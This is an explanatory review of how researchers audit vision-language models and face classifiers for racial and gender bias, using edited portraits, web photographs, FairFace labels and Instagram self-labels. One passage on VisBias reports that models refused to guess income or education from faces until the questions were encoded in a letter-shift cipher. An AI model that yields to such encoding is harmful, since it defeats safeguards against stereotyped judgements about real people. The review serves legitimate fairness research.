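These percentages measure how consistent a preference is, not how large. A model that would estimate $80,000 for every woman and $80,500 for every man could choose the man every time. Discarding inconsistent answers removes the most closely matched pairs, but this affected only about 2.4% of all comparisons. Most of the other discarded comparisons were refusals. On perceived safety, the share of usable answers differed by about 11 percentage points between races, so those results partly reflect which pairs got usable answers.

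The wording of the prompt is a bigger limitation. The prompt asked the models to approximate how people in society might judge others, "even if these judgments may reflect stereotypes". A model that could reproduce common stereotypes perfectly but never acted on them would look extremely biased on this task. The results are therefore better evidence of which stereotypes the models have learned than of how they would treat an applicant.

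In the second task, the models saw one picture at a time and chose one of six salary brackets or one of four levels of education. All four models placed men in higher salary brackets than women on average, and most non-white groups in lower brackets than white people. GPT-5 rated women as more educated than men, although it had tended to choose the man as more educated in the first task. This reversal may be because only the first task instructed the models to imitate society.

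The evidence is also weaker in the second task. Chen and colleagues repeatedly resampled the photographs to estimate how much the results depended on which 48 were used. In the first task, the gender gap was distinguishable from zero in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question, and the racial gap in 10. In the second, the gender gap was distinguishable from zero in one of eight combinations, and the racial gap in four. Chen and colleagues put more weight on a measure of how far the groups' answers diverge, which was above zero in all eight. But like MaxToxicity, that measure can't be negative and chance alone makes it positive, so a value above zero isn't evidence of a real difference between groups.

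Flipping the pictures left to right, which gives a sense of the random variation, changed the salary bracket in about 18% of cases and the level of education in about 9%. The paper doesn't report how often changing the face changed the salary bracket. That figure would need to be well above 18% before an auditor could conclude much from a single pair of pictures, although random changes average out over many photographs.

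The researchers also asked the models for a short reason with each answer. For 57% of the salary answers and 65% of the education answers, the models gave a reason based on something in the scene, such as the setting, and not the face. The scene was the same in all ten versions, so it can't explain why the answers differed between them. An auditor who trusted the models' explanations would have missed the effect of the faces.

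The third task is closest to a real decision. The model acted as a hiring manager and recommended a salary after receiving an occupation, a short biography and one of the portraits. The team paired each of an occupation's 80 portraits with all 50 of its biographies, so every model made 4,000 recommendations per occupation and 24,000 in total. The team removed names and gendered pronouns from the biographies. A few clues may have remained, but they could not favour any group, since all groups had the same biographies.

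For this task, the paper reports results for Llama, GPT-5 and Gemini. Across all occupations combined, race made a statistically significant difference for Llama (p < 0.001) but not for GPT-5 (p = 0.055) or Gemini (p = 0.470). Gender made no significant difference for any of them. Within individual occupations, race mattered in all six for Llama, three for Gemini and one for GPT-5. Some of the largest gaps were in the recommendations for CEOs, where a few very high salaries can move the average.

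Even these p-values are probably too low. The calculation treats each combination of a photograph and a biography as independent, but each edited picture appears with 50 biographies, and each occupation has only eight independent scenes. If the editor happened to make one Black CEO look unusually tired, that could lower 50 recommendations at once.

### The same questions about photographs from the web

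Chen and colleagues compared FOCUS with an uncontrolled set to find out what the editing had achieved. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) had built that set for *VisBias* by searching Google Images for combinations of race, gender and occupation and keeping pictures whose descriptions stated all three. It has ten pictures for each combination of five races, two genders and seven occupations, or 700 in total. The labels come from whoever wrote the descriptions, who may have known the person or only seen the picture.

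Several of the models that Huang and colleagues tested refused to guess people's income or education. When the researchers encoded the questions with a cipher that shifts every letter by three places, two of those models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4V, answered. Gemini tended to assign higher incomes to men. When models described the pictures freely, the word "doctor" was more typical of descriptions of men and "nurse" of descriptions of women, even though the set has as many male nurses as female ones. This comparison is observational, so it can't rule out that stethoscopes were easier to see on the male doctors than on the female ones.

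The comparison with FOCUS uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence between one group's answers, $p_g$, and everyone's, $p$:

$$\text{JSD}(p_g, p) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_g \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_g + p)$$

Here $\text{KL}(a \,\|\, b) = \sum_o a(o) \ln \frac{a(o)}{b(o)}$, summed over the possible answers. Suppose there are only two brackets and the model places half of all people in the higher one, but 70% of one group. The divergence, multiplied by 100 as in the paper's tables, is about 2.1. It would be about 21.6 if the model placed the whole group there. Placing 30% of the group in the higher bracket would also give 2.1, and placing none there would also give 21.6, so the measure doesn't show whether a group did better or worse.

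These are the divergences for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model in the comparison.

| Group | Salary, VisBias | Salary, FOCUS | Education, VisBias | Education, FOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 19.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Middle Eastern | 25.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Asian | 12.6 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Latino | 11.5 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| White | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Women | 7.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
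| Men | 11.7 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 0.8 |

Every group's salary divergence was lower in FOCUS than in VisBias, and for Black people it fell from 19.4 to 3.9. Clothes, settings and other features that differ between the groups in web photographs may account for most of the divergence in VisBias. But the two sets also differ in other ways, such as the occupations they cover. VisBias includes basketball players and firefighters, while FOCUS includes teachers instead.

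On education, the divergence for Black people rose from 2.5 to 4.9. A confound may have hidden part of the difference before. If Black people in web photographs more often appear in settings that suggest a university degree, and the model otherwise assigns Black faces less education, the two effects partly cancel until the auditor removes the difference in settings. The rise could also be due to chance, since FOCUS has only 96 pictures per race. The choice of editor may matter too. In the small test with the OpenAI editor, Gemini's education divergences changed by as much as 5 on average, about the same as the full 4.9 for Black people.

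### Perceived race and the bundle of sticks

Even if all of these technical problems were solved and the editor changed only the face, the auditor would still have to decide what the edit had varied. On a common definition, someone suffers racial discrimination if they would have been treated better "had their race and only their race been different" (*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, 2025).

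This definition causes two problems for statisticians. Nobody can reassign a person's race for an experiment. Race also shapes schooling, work and much else, so adjusting for these things removes part of its effect, but not adjusting for them means comparing people in very different circumstances.

*Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) proposes studying the perception of race instead. An experimenter can vary what an employer perceives, and anything that happened before the employer perceived it counts as background. An earlier blog post, *Causation and Manipulation, V* (Greiner, 2006), noted that the timing of this perception can decide entire lawsuits, because it determines which facts a researcher may adjust for. The drawback is that the method ignores earlier injustice. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann,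 2019) quotes Greiner and Rubin's admission that much depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events".

In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) include skin colour, name, dialect and neighbourhood among the components of race that a researcher can vary one at a time. They prefer to say that experiments vary a signal of race, because the experimenter controls the signal but not how the viewer interprets it. In an early response to their paper, *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality* (2014), a political scientist suggested that such experiments may vary only the conditions under which people encounter race, and neither race nor its components.

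An edit meant to signal a race may not change the race viewers perceive, and this affects estimates of how much perceived race matters. Rose (2022), an economist, argues that researchers should measure the "first stage", meaning how much a cue changes perceived race. Suppose viewers see 80% of the intended Black versions as Black, and 5% of the intended white versions. The edit then changes perceived race in 75% of cases. If it lowers the average salary guess by $3,000, the effect of perceived race is about $3,000 / 0.75, or $4,000. This holds only if the edit affects the guess solely through perceived race, so an edit that also made people look older would invalidate the calculation. Nobody can do this calculation for human viewers of the FOCUS pictures, because no people have labelled them.

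### No such thing as the same person in another race

Kohler-Hausmann argues that two candidates cannot be identical except for race, because race is a system of social meanings that changes how people interpret everything else about a candidate. For example, if a city has long neglected the schools in its Black neighbourhoods, an employer may value the same high school diploma less on a Black applicant's résumé. An experimenter could give both applicants diplomas from a mostly white school, but employers might then draw conclusions about the Black applicant that they wouldn't draw about the white one. Every way of making the two equal depends on a judgement about what the credentials mean.

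On her view, race can be varied alone only if it is merely a physical sign, like freckles. But then laws against racial discrimination would have no particular justification, just as there is no constitutional amendment protecting people with freckles. She thinks discrimination is wrong because of the history and meaning that the experiment was supposed to remove. She objects to the bundle of sticks on similar grounds. If the components get their meaning from each other, changing one may change what the rest mean.

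Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, state the objection in terms of causal diagrams. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. The usual diagram has one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission. Using this diagram assumes modularity, which means that each mechanism could change while the other stayed the same. They argue that some of the supposed effects of sex are part of what it is to be a woman in a given society, and that removing them would leave only a bodily feature.

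Varying perceived race does not fully solve this problem. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) point out in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that people who perceive someone as Black often also form beliefs about that person's income or criminal record. If researchers hold these beliefs constant, they may remove part of the perception they set out to study, but if they let the beliefs vary, they measure more than a reaction to skin colour. The choice depends on which reactions count as unfair, which can't be decided by statistics.

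This argument also applies to vision-language models, because a model may associate a face with a social class. It doesn't make the audit pointless, and the two scholars explicitly accept that empirical tests of discrimination are possible. But it suggests that the auditor should adjust for unintended changes to the picture, and not for what the model infers from the person's race. For example, if the editor adds grey hair to the Black versions, the auditor should remove or adjust for that difference. But when the model assumes that a Black man in an unchanged suit earns less, that assumption is part of how the model treats him, and adjusting for it would hide what the auditor is looking for. Hairstyle falls in between, because a texture that is unusual for the intended group may look odd, which could justify changing it, while a change in length is hard to justify.

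### Names on résumés

Employment researchers met the same problem earlier, in résumé audits. If a résumé gets more replies under the name Emily Walsh than a matching one under Lakisha Washington, the name must be the reason, but employers may infer something about the applicant's family income from the name as well as her race.

Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, applied this design to language models that screen job applicants, judge loan applications and prioritise patients. Each applicant or patient appeared under six kinds of name (white, Black or Hispanic, male or female). The researchers found that the names conveyed race almost perfectly, but that impressions of social class varied with race. They therefore interpret any gap as a response to everything a name suggests, not to race alone.

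Morla and colleagues' results also show how easily such an audit can report bias that isn't there. They compared the spread between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the difference between two runs of the same profile. In an early draft, they reported that the spread was about 2.4 times as large and called this a substantial disparity. But six scores that vary only by chance typically span about 2.25 times as much as two, so chance explained nearly all of the ratio. After correcting for this, they found only small differences in some of the hiring tests, and in those tests the white male names scored lowest.

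Every version of a FOCUS photograph shows the same suit and office, which limits how much a model can infer about class from the face. A name on a bare résumé comes without that context, so the reader is left to imagine the applicant's background. But edited faces may also differ in age or attractiveness, which a printed name doesn't show.

### One lawyer, three interpretations

One of the FOCUS photographs of a lawyer is edited to show a white man in one version and a Black man in another, both in the same suit. A model could place the white man in the bracket above $100,000 and the Black man in the one below.

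Under Greiner and Rubin's approach, the model is the decision-maker, and the relevant moment is when it receives the picture, after the lawyer's education and clothes are already fixed. If the edit changed only the lawyer's perceived race, the auditor can conclude that changing it to Black lowered the model's guess by one bracket.

The edit changed skin colour, facial features and perhaps hair, but not the lawyer's name, accent or neighbourhood. Sen and Wasow's approach therefore supports the narrower claim that the auditor has measured the effect of those facial signals. A Black-sounding name might have a larger or smaller effect.

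Kohler-Hausmann would deny that the suit means the same thing on both men. The model might treat the white man as a partner and the Black man as a junior lawyer. She could still call the lower guess for the Black man discriminatory, but the auditor would have to argue that two lawyers who present themselves this way should get the same answer.

That argument is easier to make for some tasks than for others. If Black lawyers earn less on average, a lower guess at a Black lawyer's pay may be more accurate, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it is unfair. A hiring manager who recommends a lower salary for the Black lawyer with the same biography would help create the pay gap. The salary recommendations are therefore the easiest to judge morally, although they also produced the weakest evidence of bias.

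Under all three views, auditors can report that changing the face changed the answer. They can also call this the effect of race only if they accept that "race" here means perceived race, or a few of its visible signs.

### Passing the test with unequal errors

A model that gives the same answer for every version of a face can still make more mistakes on one group. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) showed this with photographs from two standard collections, CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). They used an image editor to change the apparent sex of the person in each photograph, and called the edited sets CelebA-CF and LFW-CF.

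Unlike the FOCUS team, another team relied on people to check its edits. Five annotators judged each pair of pictures by features such as the jawline, brow and facial hair, and the team kept only the pairs that at least three of them accepted. That left 230 of 720 CelebA pairs and 144 of 632 LFW pairs. Five other people then confirmed that the edit had changed the apparent sex correctly in 96.5% of the remaining CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs. A human check can therefore remove most of a set, but this team used an older editor, so the low share of pairs it kept is weak evidence about FOCUS.

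The classifiers recognised blond hair in CelebA and smiles in LFW. Jung and colleagues measured how often the edit changed a classifier's answer. On the original photographs, they compared how often the classifier gave each answer for women and men with the same true label, for example how often it recognised blond hair on blond women and on blond men, and took the largest gap.

| Classifier for blond hair | Answers changed by the edit | Gap between women and men |
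|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.3% | 47.1 points |
| Trained to ignore the edit | 2.5% | 51.0 points |
| Also trained to rely less on hair length | 4.4% | 13.2 points |

Training the classifier to ignore the edit made it much more consistent but slightly widened the gap between women and men. The smile classifier showed the same pattern, with a smaller gap. This surprised the researchers because Anthis and Veitch, in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, had shown that counterfactual fairness (measured here by consistency) implies group fairness (measured here by the gap) under certain conditions.

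The researchers suggest hair length as the explanation, as in the studies of parliamentary portraits. The edit changed the face but not the hair length, so a classifier could ignore the face and still depend on the hair. When the researchers edited hair length instead, the answer changed in 15.3% of pictures for the ordinary classifier and in 20.4% for the one trained to ignore the sex edit.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a classifier recognises blond hair in 95% of blond people with long hair and in 45% of those with short hair, whatever their sex. A face edit that leaves the hair alone never changes its answer, so it passes the counterfactual test perfectly. If 80% of blond women but only 10% of blond men have long hair, the recognition rates are

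$$\text{women: } 0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 45\% = 85\%$$

$$\text{men: } 0.1 \times 95\% + 0.9 \times 45\% = 50\%$$

The same could happen with salaries. A model that estimates the same salary for all ten versions of each FOCUS lawyer could still underestimate Black lawyers' salaries in ordinary photographs, if their clothes or offices differ from those of white lawyers and the difference affects its estimates. To find that gap, an auditor would need photographs like those in VisBias and the lawyers' real salaries.

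## FairFace: race labels given by crowdworkers and by classifiers

To compare lawyers of different races in ordinary photographs, an auditor first needs a race label for each lawyer, often across thousands of pictures. Many researchers leave the labeling to a classifier trained on FairFace, a collection of 108,501 face photographs labeled by race, gender and age. The CausalFace team, for example, used one to find the directions that change a generated face's race. All this work relies on FairFace's race labels, which are based on how crowdworkers perceived the people in the photographs.

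### Seven groups and a majority of three

Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built FairFace so that white faces would not dominate it. They took most of the photographs from YFCC-100M, a public collection of Flickr photographs. They based the race labels on the US census categories, but counted Latino as a race and split up the broader groups. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few photographs of them. That left seven groups: white, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino.

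To balance the groups, FairFace first collected labels for 7,125 randomly chosen faces and estimated the racial mix of each country's photographs. It then adjusted how many pictures to take from each country, and stopped sampling from the United States and Europe once it had enough white faces.

Balancing FairFace by race evened out the group sizes but probably little else. The white faces must come disproportionately from American and European photographs, so cameras, clothes and settings may also differ between the groups. Comparisons between the groups are therefore observational.

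Three workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk labelled each face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo kept a label if at least two workers chose it. If all three disagreed, three new workers labelled the face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded the picture if those three did not agree either. The researchers then trained a model on the labels they had kept and re-checked by hand every face whose label differed from the model's prediction.

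The majority rule never removes a face when viewers waver between only two labels, because at least two of the three workers always agree. If 60% of viewers would call a type of face Latino and 40% would call it Middle Eastern, a panel of three would label it Latino 65% of the time, and a second panel would contradict the first on 46% of such faces. The re-check with a model catches some of these cases, but it can't catch a mistake that the workers made consistently, because the model learns the same mistake.

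### The photographs as an audit set

For the version published in 2021, Kärkkäinen and Joo also used the photographs to test four commercial gender classifiers. They ran the test in August 2019 on 7,476 adult faces, with equal numbers from each race, gender and age group.

IBM's system classified 75.8% of Black women and 91.0% of white women correctly. Face++ did worst on Indian women (77.0%). Amazon's accuracy was 90.1% for Black women, 92.3% for white women and 95.1% for Indian women. Skin colour alone doesn't easily explain Amazon's results, since the Indian faces in the set are darker than the white ones. A year earlier, Amazon's system had misclassified 31% of the darker-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits. Its software may have improved since then, but the two tests don't show by how much, because they used different pictures and labelled gender differently.

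Microsoft's system failed to find about a fifth of the faces, missing men more often than women, so its results depend on how the auditor treats missed faces. Accuracy is higher for women than for men in six of the seven racial groups if every missed face counts as an error, but higher for men in six of the seven if missed faces are excluded.

### The classifier on other people's photographs

A classifier trained on FairFace is useful to other researchers only if it works on pictures from elsewhere. Kärkkäinen and Joo tested theirs on about 21,000 faces from three outside sources: tweets from France, Iraq, the Philippines and Venezuela, news photographs, and pictures of protests and other crowds. Crowdworkers had labelled these faces too. The table shows the share of faces in each group that the classifier labelled as the workers had, averaged over the three sources.

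| Crowdworkers' label | Same label from the classifier |
|---|---|
| White | 92.8% |
| Black | 81.5% |
| East Asian | 76.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 74.2% |
| Indian | 61.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.6% |
| Latino | 24.7% |

The classifier's overall accuracy on race is 81.5%, which is high mainly because roughly six in ten of these faces were white. An auditor who used that figure for a study of Latino faces would overstate accuracy by more than 50 points. Merging the East Asian and Southeast Asian groups raises their accuracy to 88.3%, so most errors on Southeast Asian faces came from confusing them with East Asian ones. The paper's abstract describes accuracy as consistent across race and gender groups, which is true of the classifier's gender labels (96.2% for white faces and 95.1% for all others) but not of its race labels.

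These percentages measure agreement with crowdworkers, so a low percentage could come from errors by the workers, the classifier or both. If the workers labelled Latino faces almost at random, even a perfect classifier would score badly.

### Does "white" mean the same in every collection?

Khan and Fu compared classifiers trained on FairFace and three other collections used in fairness research, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW. All four have categories for Black, white, Asian and South Asian people. They reasoned that a classifier learns whatever rules a collection's annotators followed. If two classifiers label the same face differently, their collections probably define the categories differently, or one collection lacked faces of that kind.

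Each classifier did worse on the other collections than on the one it was trained on. The FairFace classifier matched 85.7% of FairFace's labels and 81.0% of the others'. The BFW classifier fell from 90.3% to 72.2%; BFW has many pictures of only 800 people. Agreement among the four classifiers also varied by category. This table gives the kappa scores, with a column for each collection that supplied test faces.

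| Category | BFW | FairFace | LAOFIW | RFW | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Asian | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| South Asian | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| White | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Khan and Fu recommend comparing these scores with each other instead of reading them as absolute values. If there were four equally common categories, two classifiers would agree by chance on a quarter of faces. An average score of 0.78 would then mean that they agree on about 84% of Black faces, and the lowest score, 0.44 for white faces in FairFace, would mean agreement on about 58%.

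Khan and Fu suspect that the collections contain a narrow range of Black and Asian faces and a wider range of white and South Asian ones, which could make "Black" look like a more trustworthy label than it is. Their test for stereotypes used eight ethnic groups, two from each broad region, and in every region the classifiers agreed much more about one group than about the other. Agreement was 0.89 for Gambians, far higher than for Ethiopians, and agreement for Filipinos (0.47) and Sardinians (0.49) was about half that for Koreans and Icelanders. Khan and Fu point out that most of the African diaspora in the United States has roots in West or Central Africa. If the collections draw heavily on American pictures, they may contain few East African faces.

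A narrow collection is a plausible explanation for the Ethiopians' and Filipinos' scores, but a weaker one for the Baloch, who had the lowest score. The Baloch live between the Middle East and South Asia, and none of the four categories clearly fits them, so the classifiers might disagree even after training on thousands of Baloch faces.

Khan and Fu also used BFW and RFW, which contain several photographs of each person, to test whether disagreement between classifiers depended on the photograph or the person. The classifiers disagreed about some people in picture after picture. An auditor who drops disputed faces therefore mostly removes the same kinds of people every time, and collecting more photographs of them won't get them back into the set.

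### Generated faces and 19 raters

Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, applied the FairFace classifier to 56,000 faces made by eight image generators. Each generator produced 1,000 portraits of "a person" for each of seven prompts, one with no emotion and six that each named an emotion, such as happy or angry. When the prompt named no emotion, three generators produced white faces more than 80% of the time, and four produced no young Black women.

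Wei and colleagues justify their choice of classifier partly by its 90% accuracy for race on the Chicago Face Database, a set of posed studio photographs. That figure is for merged categories. They started with five groups, found that the classifier performed much worse on Latino and Indian faces, and pooled these with Middle Eastern faces as "Others". As a result, the audit can't detect when a generator often shows Indian people but never shows Latino people.

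The results for Black faces are more reliable. FairFace labelled none of the 1,000 neutral portraits from one generator, SANA, as Black. If it mistook even 1% of other faces for Black ones, it should have labelled about ten of these portraits Black. It could still miss Black faces, but the 19 people described below identified them almost perfectly, so there is little reason to think they are hard to recognise in these pictures. Labels for white faces were less reliable. When the prompt requested a happy white person, FairFace labelled the face white only 70% of the time.

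Wei and colleagues tested whether people also find the merged groups hard to identify. They showed 19 raters 300 generated faces, 50 from each of six groups, and asked for their first impression. The raters gave the intended answer for 97% of Black faces, 96% of Asian faces and 89% of white faces. They labeled Middle Eastern faces Indian more often than Middle Eastern, and labeled Latino faces Middle Eastern about as often as Latino.

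Wei and colleagues conclude that no classifier could reliably separate these three groups by appearance. Their study supports a narrower claim, because it counted an answer as correct if it matched the label in the prompt used to generate the image. They noticed that two of the generators produced images of Indian people who closely resembled Latino people. A rater who calls such a face Latino may be describing it accurately, in which case the error occurred when the image was generated.

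Raters did much better with *SynPain* (Taati, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025), another synthetic set, built to test software that detects pain in faces. Two annotators chose the intended race for 93.0% and 90.5% of the faces, with a kappa of 0.92, even though the five groups included South Asian and Middle Eastern people. The set had no Latino group, which removes one of the most confusing options. The prompts also mostly named nationalities, such as Nigerian or Dutch, and the researchers had already removed pictures that didn't follow the prompt. Two annotators are too few for a firm conclusion, but how well people can tell these groups apart evidently depends on the image generator and the list of answers.

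### Three labellers, one set of pictures

Counting the groups in a set of pictures can give quite different results with different automatic labellers. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, trained image generators to show a wider range of people, and measured the result with CLIP, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL and FairFace. They generated 16 pictures for each of 200 prompts about occupations and sorted them into five groups (white, Black, Asian, Indian and Latino). If $p_d$ is the share of pictures in group $d$, their Fairness Score for five groups is

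$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_d |p_d - 0.2|}{1.6}$$

It is 1 if all groups are equally common and 0 if everyone belongs to the same one.

| Generator | CLIP | Qwen | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, original | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, trained | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| FLUX.1, original | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| FLUX.1, trained | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.58 |

The scores in a row differ only because of the labeller. They also put a floor under the disagreement about individual pictures. Relabelling one picture can change the sum in the formula by at most two divided by the number of pictures. For the original Stable Diffusion, the sums for Qwen and FairFace are 1.14 and 0.81. If each labeller gave every picture a single label, the two must therefore have disagreed on at least 17% of the pictures, and on at least 22% for the original FLUX. The true rates could be much higher,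 because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. (FairFace also skips pictures in which it finds no face, which makes these minimums approximate.)

All three labellers still show that training helped, so a comparison of two generators using the same labeller is more trustworthy than a claim such as "12% of these people are Latino".

It matters which labeller the developers used in training, though. Onoda and colleagues rewarded the generator according to CLIP's labels. When they increased the number of pictures that the method compares at a time, all three scores rose at first, but beyond about five pictures only CLIP's kept rising. Some of the later gains apparently showed up only when the pictures were scored with CLIP's labels.

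### What wrong labels do to a gap

So far the labels have mostly served to count people. In a bias audit they define the groups, and mistakes then change the size of the gap between them. Suppose a vision-language model guesses "high income" for a share $\mu_W$ of white people and a share $\mu_B$ of Black people, and the auditor wants to know $\mu_W - \mu_B$ but has only a classifier's labels. Two numbers describe the labels. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of faces labelled Black that really belong in the Black group. The negative predictive value, NPV, is the share of faces labelled white that really belong in the white group. ("Really" means according to whichever kind of label suits the question.)

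The faces labelled Black are then a mixture, and so are the faces labelled white:

$$\text{labelled Black: } \text{PPV}\,\mu_B + (1-\text{PPV})\,\mu_W$$

$$\text{labelled white: } \text{NPV}\,\mu_W + (1-\text{NPV})\,\mu_B$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives

$$\text{observed gap} = \text{true gap} \times (\text{PPV} + \text{NPV} - 1)$$

With a PPV of 0.8 and an NPV of 0.9, the measured gap is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7 times the true gap. If the model predicts "high income" for 60% of white people and 50% of Black people, the auditor sees 59% and 52%, a gap of seven points instead of ten. The same rule applies to edited faces. If 80% of intended Black versions and 5% of intended white versions look Black to viewers, the measured gap is 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.75 times the true gap.

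PPV and NPV depend on the mix of faces, and papers usually report accuracy instead. If a classifier labels 90% of Black faces and 90% of white faces correctly, PPV and NPV are both 0.9 in a set that is half Black, and a ten-point gap appears as eight points. In a set of 1,000 faces where only 100 are Black, the same classifier labels 90 of the Black faces and 90 of the 900 white faces as Black, so half of the "Black" group is white. The factor drops to about 0.49, and the ten-point gap appears as less than five points. A classifier whose accuracy was measured on a balanced set is therefore least reliable on found photographs in which one group is rare.

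When labels are close to guesswork, the factor is close to zero. An audit comparing Latino and Middle Eastern faces like those the 19 raters saw might find no gap even if the model treated the two groups very differently.

An auditor can label a random sample by hand, estimate PPV and NPV from it, and divide the observed gap by the factor. This also magnifies the uncertainty, so an observed gap of 4.9 points, give or take 3, becomes 10 points, give or take 6. With more than two groups, the formula needs more terms because a face wrongly labelled Latino could belong to any of the other groups.

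### When the same cue misleads the labeller and moves the model

The formula holds only if mislabelled people get the same average outcome as correctly labelled people of the same true group. Research on race perception gives some reason to doubt this. Freeman and colleagues found that janitor's clothes can make viewers more likely to answer "Black". Khan and Fu cite research showing that a person's education influences how others judge their race, and note that annotators can infer education from clothes or the rest of the picture. A model that guesses salaries is likely to respond to the same cues.

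Khan and Fu cite findings that people's own racial identity also affects how they classify others, and that observers agree less about people who are neither white nor Black. They also cite a study of Brazil in which observers were more consistent about lighter-skinned people than about darker-skinned ones. In the face collections, by contrast, the Black category had the highest agreement. If many of the annotators and photographs were American, that agreement may partly reflect how Americans decide who is Black, and someone who counts as Black in the United States may not in Brazil.

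In an invented example, a set has 100 Black and 100 white people, with half of each group in suits and half in work clothes. The audited model guesses $70,000 for white people in suits and $50,000 for white people in work clothes. Its guesses for Black people in the same clothes are $10,000 lower, so the true gap is $10,000. The labeller gets 20 people of each race wrong, so PPV and NPV are both 0.8 and the factor is 0.6.

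| Who gets the wrong label | Observed gap in favour of white people |
|---|---|
| 20 people from each group, regardless of clothes | $6,000 |
| 20 white people in work clothes and 20 Black people in suits | $14,000 |
| 20 white people in suits and 20 Black people in work clothes | −$2,000 |

Given Freeman and colleagues' result, we would expect human labellers to produce the second row. Their mistakes put more people in work clothes in the "Black" group and more people in suits in the "white" group, which adds $8,000 to the gap. The third row could happen if the labeller relied on how dark the skin looks in the photograph. People in suits might be at dimly lit evening events and people in work clothes outdoors in the sun, so white guests look darker and Black builders lighter than they are. These errors subtract $8,000 from the gap, and the model appears to favour Black people.

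Dividing by 0.6 gives the right answer in the first row, but it gives a gap of about $23,000 in the second and a gap of about $3,000 in the wrong direction in the third. An auditor could not detect these errors from accuracy figures, because all three labellers have the same accuracy.

Showing the labeller only the face reduces the influence of clothes on the label. Khan and Fu gave their classifiers cropped faces, and they treat the influence of clothes on the original annotators as noise that such a classifier can largely ignore. Lighting, hair and smiles remain in the cropped picture and can affect both the label and the audited model's output.

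The auditor can check for this directly in the hand-labelled sample by comparing, within each true group, the model's average guess for people the classifier labelled wrongly with its average guess for people it labelled correctly. For white people in the example, these averages would be $60,000 and about $60,000 in the first case, $50,000 and about $62,500 in the second, and $70,000 and about $57,500 in the third. A difference like those in the second and third cases means that the simple correction will fail, and that the auditor should estimate the gap from the hand-labelled faces instead.

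## Gender labels: what annotators and classifiers can read from a face

Gender labels look far more dependable than race labels, but the evidence only compares one outside judgement with another. The FairFace classifier matched crowdworkers' gender labels for more than 95% of faces from outside sources, and when Girrbach and colleagues compared their gender classifier with two human labellers, they found no confusion between "male" and "female". If every viewer takes a trans man for a woman, their labels will agree with one another but contradict what he would say about himself.

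### Four meanings of "gender"

Sex is a biological category based on anatomy, chromosomes and hormones. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both, neither or something else. Gender expression is how a person presents their gender through clothes, hair, makeup and manner. Perceived gender is the gender a viewer infers. Trans people have a gender identity that differs from the sex assigned to them at birth, while cisgender people have one that matches it. Non-binary people have a gender identity that is not simply "man" or "woman".

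A portrait records part of a person's gender expression, and viewers can form an impression from it, so researchers can measure perceived gender by asking them. Sex shows only indirectly, through features such as a beard, and identity doesn't show unless the person has written it somewhere. Viewers may not know which cues they used. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) cites research showing that people judge gender partly from posture, dress and voice, then justify the judgement by pointing to the body.

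### Photographs labelled by hashtag

Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, tested commercial gender classifiers on photographs of people who had stated their own gender. Seven queer, trans or non-binary contacts suggested gender terms, and the researchers chose seven that were common on Instagram and unlikely to have several meanings: #man, #woman, #transman, #transwoman, #nonbinary, #genderqueer and #agender. They collected pictures from Instagram's recent posts because the top posts feed favours celebrities and influencers. They kept only clear, unfiltered pictures of a single face at least three-quarters visible. The set has 350 photographs per hashtag, or 2,450 in total.

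The researchers first surveyed ten services. Every service that classified gender offered only two labels, usually "male" and "female", though Clarifai used "masculine" and "feminine". They then ran the photographs through four of the classifiers, counting "male" as correct for #man and #transman and "female" as correct for #woman and #transwoman.

| Hashtag | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
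|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99.4% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| #man | 95.4% | 98.3% | 97.4% | 99.4% | 97.6% |
| #transwoman | 90.6% | 77.4% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 87.3% |
| #transman | 61.7% | 76.0% | 71.4% | 72.8% | 70.5% |

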